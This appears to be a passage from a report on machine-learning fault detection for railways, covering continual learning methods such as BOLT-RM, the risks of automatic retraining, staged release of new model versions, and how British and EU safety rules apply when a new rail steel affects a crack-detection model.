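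The two approaches also work together. Zou and colleagues supply their model with the calculated fault frequencies as well as the vibration. *Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Electrical Submersible Pumps* (2026) starts with seven hand-designed vibration features from each of 6,032 recordings. Different faults overlapped in these features, so the researchers trained a network to place recordings of the same fault close together and those of different faults further apart. They tested it by leaving out one pump at a time and report that it generalised to the unseen pumps. For a railway with few labels, known physics plus a small amount of learning is a reasonable first choice, and a pretrained model is worth trying if enough confirmed faults remain to test it.

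*Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis* (2026) uses a simple method to compare pretrained models without fine-tuning them. Each model converts recordings from a chain conveyor into features, and the software compares a new recording with its nearest neighbours among stored examples. An operator could run the same test before paying for a larger project, though a conveyor running at a single speed is a much easier case than a railway.

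### Learning new conditions without forgetting old ones

Retraining a model only on new data can make it perform worse on old data. A crack model trained only on new steel would learn a threshold of 0, and half of the healthy old rails would trigger alerts. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning methods are meant to prevent it. Hurtado and colleagues divide these methods into three types.

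Regularisation discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier conditions. In elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

new loss + (c/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates its importance for the old data and c sets the strength of the penalty. This needs no old data, but it becomes less effective as the number of conditions grows. Architecture methods give each condition its own weights, so the model grows, and the software has to know which condition each reading belongs to. Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Hurtado and colleagues consider replay significantly more effective against forgetting, but the few maintenance studies they found had mostly used regularisation.

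None of these methods can help if the readings do not show which conditions apply. A crack model given only the score might use a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the best values for the two steels. It would then find only 77% of cracks in new steel and flag 23% of healthy old rails. With the steel grade as an input, the model could use the best threshold for each steel.

### BOLT-RM

The most detailed railway test of continual learning covered here is *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance*, which introduces BOLT-RM, a system for detecting two kinds of wheel damage: flat spots, and polygonisation, a regular waviness around the wheel. All the data come from simulations of a passenger or freight train crossing a stretch of track fitted with one accelerometer and one strain gauge. The track's unevenness is modelled on measurements from Portugal's Northern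 Line. The researchers divided the runs into ten groups, or domains, that arrive in sequence. Five types of traffic, such as fast peak-season trains and slow, lightly loaded winter trains, each appear twice.

The system turns each signal into an image. It divides the signal's values into levels and counts how often each level follows another. Each pixel then gives the transition probability between the levels at two moments in the signal. A small neural network classifies the image, using two convolutional layers that scan it for local patterns.

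When a new domain arrives, the system trains another small network on it, along with earlier domains on which the whole collection of networks does badly. It weights each earlier domain by

weight ∝ exp(average loss)

so a domain with an average loss of 1.2 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. Within each network, the domains share a feature extractor but have separate classifiers. The older networks do not change. To classify a reading, the system averages the outputs of all the networks that trained on its domain. It therefore combines replay with separate weights, and borrows from boosting the idea of concentrating on what earlier models got wrong.

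The researchers compared it with isolated networks that each learned from one domain. They also varied the maximum number of domains used in each training round.

| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Average accuracy just after learning each domain | Forgetting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolated networks | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| BOLT-RM, 3 domains | 78% | 62% | 0 |
| BOLT-RM, 5 domains (default) | 93% | 73% | 0.0003 |
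| BOLT-RM, 8 domains | 83% | 76% | 0.078 |
| BOLT-RM, 10 domains | 95% | 76% | 0.002 |

The third column is the paper's measure of forward transfer, which is how much earlier learning helps with a new domain. Forgetting, its measure of backward transfer, is the average drop from a domain's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, as a fraction. Replay from five domains almost eliminated forgetting and raised final accuracy by 39 percentage points over the isolated networks. Choosing the hardest domains also mattered, as accuracy fell to 85% when half of the chosen domains were the easiest ones.

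The isolated networks are a weak comparison, however. They went through their data only once, whereas BOLT-RM could return to a domain in later rounds, so some of its advantage may come from extra training. The version that could use all ten domains is closer to ordinary retraining on everything, and it did slightly better than the default. The case for BOLT-RM is therefore that it needs less computation and less old data than full retraining, not that it is more accurate. The fall from 93% with five domains to 83% with eight suggests that results vary a good deal between settings. The main results come from the best of ten runs with different settings, which probably makes them too optimistic.

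*Lifelong Predictive Maintenance for Railway Fault Diagnosis* (Risca, 2024), the master's thesis behind the system, gives error counts for an earlier version with 91% average accuracy. That version missed 18,205 of 171,774 damaged cases (11%) and wrongly flagged 11,695 of 88,770 healthy ones (13%). Two-thirds of the cases were damaged, so flagging every case would have been right 66% of the time, while the isolated networks in the thesis averaged 57%. If only 1% of wheels were damaged, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

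The simulation may also contain a shortcut. Damaged wheels appear only on fully loaded trains, while healthy trains carry six different load patterns. The winter domains are described as having no fully loaded trains, yet Risca reports recall for those domains, so they must contain damaged wheels. The description of winter loads may cover only the healthy trains. In that case, every fully loaded train in those domains is faulty, and a network could score well by detecting the load instead of the damage. A fairer simulation would put damaged wheels on trains with every load pattern.

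Even without a shortcut, the simulation could not test the effects of dirty or failing sensors, delayed inspection results or a kind of wheel damage that nobody had modelled. Risca leaves field trials, including on bridges and in tunnels, to future work. BOLT-RM shows that replay can limit forgetting when someone supplies correct labels and divides the data into known conditions, but a railway would have to do both itself.

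### Updating after every reading

Some systems learn from each reading as it arrives. García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams*, tested this on data from the Porto metro. The data consisted of 16 signals from a train's air compressor, recorded once a second between January and June 2022. They included three failures: one air leak in the dryer, another in equipment that uses the compressed air, and an oil leak in the compressor.

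The researchers used 606,424 samples, covering the day before each failure to the day after. They labelled the two hours before each failure as faulty too, to test whether the system could predict the failure. They calculated averages, spreads and frequency features from the signals over sliding windows of up to 23 minutes. For the main test, they kept one sample in 50. The best classifier was an adaptive random forest, a set of 50 decision trees with a drift detector on each.

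With only averages and spreads, the forest had an accuracy of 97.5% but an F1 score of 61% for the second air leak. Using all the features raised accuracy to 99.62%, with an average F1 score of 98.90% across the four classes. The system also explained its predictions by listing the sensors with abnormal readings. It processed 58 samples a second, while the compressor produces one.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the model would predict failures in service. In the test, the model classified each sample and then received the true label before the next one. If the roughly 12,000 samples were in time order, the label changed only six times, at the start and end of each faulty period. A rule that repeated the last true label would therefore be about 99.95% accurate without using any sensor data. In service, the true labels would arrive too late, because a reading can be labelled "two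 hours before a failure" only after the failure has happened.

The warning periods also make up less than a tenth of the faulty samples, so most of the score comes from failures already under way. Each type of failure occurred only once, so the test cannot show whether the model would recognise a second oil leak. A better test would train the model on some failures and have it predict later ones of the same type, with labels available only after the repair.

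### The case for and against automatic updates

The case for automatic updating is that conditions change faster than engineers can approve new models. In the Amtrak fastener study, for example, light and clutter changed too often for a fixed threshold to work well. Hurtado and colleagues describe proposals for self-maintaining systems that detect drift, handle outliers and retrain without waiting for an engineer.

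The main danger is that the model will come to treat a developing fault as normal. Suppose software monitors a bearing's temperature and updates its normal value every day:

new normal = old normal + 0.1 × (reading − old normal)

Some monitoring software recalibrates daily by moving a bearing's normal temperature a tenth of the way towards the latest reading, and it raises an alert when a reading is more than 10°C above normal. If a failing bearing warms by 0.5°C a day, the normal value rises with it and the difference settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5°C, so the software never raises an alert, however hot the bearing becomes. With a fixed normal value, it would raise one after about three weeks. The adaptive rule can detect only faults that warm the bearing by more than 1°C a day. Adding a fixed upper limit would catch the slower faults too, but it would cause some false alarms on hot days.

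Retraining can also reinforce a model's errors. Without confirmed labels, an automatic system might label every segment it flagged as cracked and every other segment as healthy. On the new steel, the old threshold of 1.5 fits those labels perfectly, so retraining would show no errors while recall stayed at 50%. For every 10,000 segments, sending crews to check the alerts would correct 13 false alarms but leave 50 cracked segments labelled as healthy. Replay can have the same problem, since a system may have to store predicted labels when true ones are unavailable, as the paper on BOLT-RM notes.

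Hurtado and colleagues describe automatic systems that maintain a collection of classifiers, adding one for each new batch of data and gradually removing the worst performers. By the end of a long summer, the worst performer may be the classifier trained on winter data, and removing it discards what the system learned about winter conditions.

It seems reasonable to automate small corrections that engineers can check against something stable, such as a brightness adjustment based on a reference plate in view of the camera. Changes to the rule that separates healthy assets from faulty ones are riskier and should wait for confirmed labels, including some for assets the model did not flag.

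### Testing and releasing a new version

A retrained model needs new tests, starting with machines, sites or materials that its training data did not include. Engineers should run it on a stored set of confirmed faults from the old conditions to check for forgetting. They should also compare the old and new versions fault by fault, because two versions that each find 93 of 100 cracks may miss different ones. Suppose that in another comparison the versions disagree on nine cracks, of which the new version finds eight and the old version one. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time.

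The railway can then run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's alerts. To find out which has better recall, inspectors need to visit only the segments where the two disagree. For the new steel, moving the threshold from 1.5 to 0 changes the result for 691 of 10,000 segments, about 43 of them cracked, so inspecting a sample of fewer than 100 of those 691 would probably show the benefit. Cracks that both versions miss do not affect this comparison, but random audits are still needed to find them.

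A staged release limits the damage if the tests missed something. If the new version has a recall of only 50% and 1% of segments are cracked, it would miss about five cracked segments in a first stage of 1,000, compared with about 50 if it were used on all 10,000. The first stage should include every important material, because a trial on one old line in summer would reveal little about how the model performs on new steel in winter. The existing inspections should continue on the first-stage segments until they have confirmed enough faults to judge the model.

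Engineers should decide in advance what result would make them return to the old version of the model. Fewer alerts or higher precision are poor guides, since both can accompany a fall in recall. Missed cracks found in an audit are better evidence, as is a drop in the scores of known cracks awaiting repair, because those segments should still score highly.

Engineers should store the old version's weights, thresholds and image-processing software together, because they need all three to return to it. They should also keep the raw readings from the trial, so that they can run the old version on them and inspect any segments it flags that the new version passed. Returning to the old version restores the old performance only if conditions have stayed the same. If the railway has since changed the camera or replaced the rails, the old version may be no more reliable than the new one, and engineers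 should return the affected track to manual inspection. Rail safety rules may also require someone to approve the change before any of these stages begins.

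## Approving a new material and assigning responsibility under rail safety rules

A railway that buys a new rail steel can know about the distribution shift months before the first reading arrives. Monitoring software has to infer most changes from the data, but the purchase order for the steel lists its grade, quantity and delivery date. Change control, in which engineers review a planned change before it goes ahead, can therefore cover the crack detector before any train runs on the new rails. However, someone has to recognise that the new steel may affect the model, and the engineer who buys the rails may never meet the analyst who maintains it.

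### From proposal to monitoring

Suppose a track engineer proposes a harder steel for 500 segments of curved track because it wears more slowly. The review would normally cover strength, welding and grinding. Reviewers should also identify which automated systems take readings from these rails or use results based on those readings.

To find out which of its models a new material could affect, the railway needs a register of them. A useful entry lists the sensor, the materials in the training data, the alert threshold and the decisions that depend on the output. The last item is easy to overlook. If a crack-detection model misses cracks in a new rail steel, a program that plans grinding from its results will schedule too little grinding on that steel, even though the program processes no images.

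Staff can then run the sensors over sample rails delivered ahead of the main order and check whether the model scores healthy rail of the new grade differently from healthy rail of the current grade. The samples will not contain cracks from service, and artificial cracks are an imperfect substitute, so tests before installation can rule out an unsuitable model but can seldom show that a model is safe. Another railway that has used the grade for years may be a better source of data on service cracks.

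Engineers re-test the model on whatever cracked samples they can get that were not used to tune it. The railway then decides what the model may be used for. It can let an alert on the new steel bring an inspection forward without letting the absence of an alert postpone one. If manual inspections continue at a safe interval, a crack the model misses is no more dangerous than it would have been without the model.

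The conditions for lifting the restriction should be in writing before the results come in. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, the model would have to flag every crack in a sample of at least 29. The railway has only about five cracks in its 500 segments, so even if the model flagged them all, the railway could show only that recall is above 55%. Six railways in the same position could pool about 30 cracks if their sensors and traffic were similar enough. A railway on its own might keep the restriction for years. Inspecting the 500 segments manually four times a year means 2,000 segment inspections annually, and the comparison between the two steels should include their cost.

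The railway monitors the new steel as a separate group from the time the first rail is laid. It should reopen the review if the mill changes its process, the model's supplier issues an update, or crews find a crack that the model missed.

### What each party has to tell the others

Four parties hold the information this process needs, although one organisation may fill two of the roles. The infrastructure manager runs the track, and the maintainer inspects and repairs it.

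| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Steel supplier | Infrastructure manager | Composition, hardness and magnetic properties, and any change in production, even under the same grade name |
| Model supplier | Infrastructure manager | Materials and sensors in the training data, test results for each material, known limits, and notice of updates |
| Infrastructure manager | Model supplier | Planned changes to materials and sensors, and confirmed labels from the new steel |
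| Infrastructure manager | Maintainer | Where the new rails are, and which inspections must continue there |
| Maintainer | Infrastructure manager | The grade actually installed, including in overnight repairs, and all inspection results, including healthy rails and missed cracks |

The infrastructure manager has to make the final decision, because no other party sees all of this. It should put the suppliers' obligations in their contracts, because a model supplier may regard the contents of its training data as a trade secret, and a railway has little power to insist on disclosure once it has paid.

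British policymakers have begun to recognise this problem for trains. According to Mondaq's *GBR Rolling Stock & Infrastructure Strategy*, a government strategy of September 2026 would give Great British Railways, the planned national rail body, access to technical documentation and intellectual property from the outset. A clause granting the same access would be useful in a contract for a crack detector.

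Great British Railways would run both the infrastructure and most passenger services, so the cameras and the track they photograph would often belong to one organisation. According to *The Railways Bill* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, the bill to create it was still before Parliament in November 2026 and would not change the safety functions of the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

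### ROGS and the Common Safety Method

The main British rules are the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS). They replaced a system of detailed safety cases, as RPC's *Second post implementation review of Railways and other guided transport systems* (2021) explains. Operators must now maintain a safety management system, meaning their own arrangements for finding and controlling risks. They must also hold a safety certificate or authorisation approved by the regulator, according to ORR's *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*. A crack detector therefore needs no separate licence under ROGS, but the infrastructure manager must control the risks of relying on it.

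The Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, governs changes to the mainline railway. The organisation proposing a change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, the organisation uses six criteria to decide whether the change is significant. Here the criteria are applied to the combination of the new steel and the old crack model.

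| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The new steel with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The worst credible outcome | A rail breaks and derails a train |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or the organisation | The steel may be well known elsewhere, but the model has no examples of it |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Laying the rail is routine, but its effect on the scores is hard to predict |
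| Monitoring | Whether staff can observe the effects and intervene | Missed cracks raise no alert |
| Reversibility | Whether the railway can go back | Replacing the rails again would be slow, though manual inspection can resume quickly |
| Additionality | Whether recent minor changes add up | The railway may also have changed a camera or cut its inspection team |

The risk is visible only when someone assesses the rail and the model together. An engineer who considered only the rail could reasonably call the change minor, since the product is proven and crews replace rails every week, and an analyst who considered only the model would find no change.

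If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and justifies accepting each risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the change with a similar system already known to be safe, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then examines the work. If the change is not significant, the proposer records its reasons and manages the risk through its ordinary safety management system.

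The first two routes are weak for the crack model. A steel that meets its product standard may make excellent rail, but meeting the standard does not establish that the model can find cracks in it. Comparison with the old steel, on which the same model has years of good results, requires the two steels to be alike in the ways that affect the model, and nobody has established that they are.

The remaining option is to estimate the risk directly. Suppose the camera model misses 6.7% of cracks in the old steel and an ultrasonic inspection misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 0.67% of cracks escape both. If the new steel raises the two rates to 50% and 30%, 15% escape both, or about 22 times as many. A railway that reused the old figure would greatly understate the risk, even with two inspection methods.

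ORR has long asked railways to think about changes early. In its *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2017), it committed to engaging with companies while they were still designing and planning a change. It also warned that smaller metros and tramways may not all have the capability and resources to manage change rigorously. These operators are the least likely to have staff who can test a machine-learning model.

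### RSSB's AI Change Toolkit

The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a British industry body, has produced a toolkit for assessing changes that involve AI. RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* describes the toolkit's three parts. The first uses open questions to help users define the change they want to make with AI. The second helps them assess that change with questions based on the Common Safety Method's significance criteria. The third directs them to guidance on the concerns they have raised.

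The first version was a proof of concept. RSSB's *Guidance to understand the implications for AI-powered solutions in rail* (2025) lists the research project as complete, but RSSB has continued to refine the two sets of questions and fill in the guidance. It reports very positive feedback from the industry. This feedback shows demand for such a tool, but it doesn't show whether users find more hazards with it.

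The toolkit is also of limited use here because RSSB designed it for people introducing an AI system, whereas the railway in the steel example introduced its model years ago and is now buying rails. The track engineer would have no obvious reason to open an AI toolkit. Adding a reference to it in the procedure for approving track materials would fix this with little effort.

### The regulator's 2026 plan

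In January 2026 three government ministers asked ORR how it would enable safe AI-powered innovation to support economic growth. ORR replied in May by publishing its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). ORR says it does not regulate AI itself. It intends to apply existing safety and economic rules to AI, without adding rules for particular technologies, so that companies can innovate without unnecessary barriers.

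Two of the plan's six actions are directly relevant to the crack model. One is a Digital Safety Strategy with a Strategic Risk Chapter, a document setting out where the industry should concentrate on a particular risk. The other is updated guidance on how ROGS and the Common Safety Method apply to digital technology. ORR's other actions cover the use of AI in authorising new equipment, its own data analysis, access to data, and possible regulatory sandboxes, where companies try new methods under supervision.

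In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised the strategy and risk chapter by the end of September. Neither appears among the ORR headlines from 14 August to 26 November listed with ORR (2026)'s announcement on investment fees and with Russell's *Rail accessibility*. ORR may have published them without a headline, but no announcement of either is known. The updated guidance, due by the end of December, is also absent from those headlines.

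Preparation had started well before the plan. ORR's *Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development* (2025) invited consultancies to bid for a contract worth an estimated £25,000 before tax. The work was due by 31 March 2026, with an extension of at most one month. The sum is small for work meant to shape how digital systems are regulated across a national railway, though ORR's own staff would presumably contribute.

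The May plan does not mention data drift, retraining or changes in the monitored equipment, but in it ORR promises guidance on managing digital safety throughout a system's life, where these topics would fit. ORR also wants manufacturers and railway companies to cooperate more on digital safety risks, and the steel example depends on that cooperation. Practical cases may come from GBRX, a technology body for Britain's railway. Its industry plan, launched in April according to Rail Engineer's *GBRX launches its rail industry AI plan*, includes infrastructure asset management among its pilot areas, and ORR intends to learn from the pilots.

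### European law and technical standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. The Act lists products covered by the rail interoperability directive, but most of its provisions do not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules under the directive. The 2026 Omnibus law postponed the Act's high-risk duties, but this makes little immediate difference to these products.

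One requirement the Commission must consider is that training data reflect the setting in which the system will work. A rule based on it could require crack detectors to be trained on the rail grades they inspect. The Commission does not have to consider the Act's separate duty on suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, although that duty is the most relevant to drift.

It is also uncertain whether a crack detector would count as a safety component. Its failure could endanger passengers, which fits the Act's definition, but software that analyses images in an office may not be part of any product authorised under the directive. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic and energy supply but not railways.

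Technical standards fill little of this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety, the discipline of making sure that protective systems work correctly or fail safely. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a railway could certify a model against. The European eddy-current standard described earlier does require equipment to handle different steel grades, and a purchaser could write the same requirement into the contract for any model that interprets the equipment's readings.

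### Whether existing safety frameworks are enough

ORR's case for relying on existing rules is strong on legal responsibility. ROGS makes an infrastructure manager responsible for controlling risk, whether an inspector or a neural network misses a crack. The Common Safety Method already covers new materials. Railways also have experience with what signalling engineers call wrong-side failures, which leave a system less safe without stopping trains. In *Command, controlling and signalling*, ORR expects companies to identify, report and thoroughly investigate these failures. A crack that a model missed could go through the same process.

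In the slides *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) takes the opposing view that engineers' traditional methods for finding hazards were designed for conventional, deterministic systems and miss risks such as concept drift. Chambers is a scientist at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, but the slides do not necessarily reflect its policy.

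Chambers proposes adapting the old methods. In a HAZOP study, for example, engineers go through a system part by part and use guide words such as "more" or "less" to imagine how each part could go wrong. Chambers adds "drift", "overconfidence" and "misinterpretation". An engineer studying a rail camera might use "drift" to ask what happens when the rails change.

Another method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by each safeguard's chance of failing. Chambers applies it to a self-driving factory vehicle that makes a navigation error because of concept drift once in ten years. The safeguards are an AI anomaly detector, a person who can take over remotely, a separate laser-based system and an emergency stop button:

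0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 collisions a year

This is a tenth of the target of 0.00001. But Chambers notes that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main model if both learned from similar data. If it always did, its factor would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the result would only just meet the target. The stop button also needs an operator. If the same person has to notice the problem before using either the remote control or the button, a second factor of 0.1 also rises to 1, and collisions become ten times more frequent than the target allows.

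The worksheets are conceptual, and Chambers reports no trial of whether engineers using the new guide words find hazards that others miss. Chambers also recommends moving from one-time assessments to reassessment triggered by events, but warns that this can miss risks that change over time. The slides do not resolve this difficulty. The purchase order for a new steel is a clear trigger, but a lens that slowly gets dirty provides none until monitoring detects the change.

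ORR is probably right that Britain does not need a separate law for crack detectors, because existing duties cover the harm. Chambers is more convincing on practice. The Common Safety Method can deal with the new steel only if someone lists the crack model among the things the steel affects, and no current British guidance is known to require that specifically. ORR's review of ROGS found low awareness of existing standards and guidance on digital technology and AI, so publishing more guidance will help little unless it reaches the track engineers who approve new rails.
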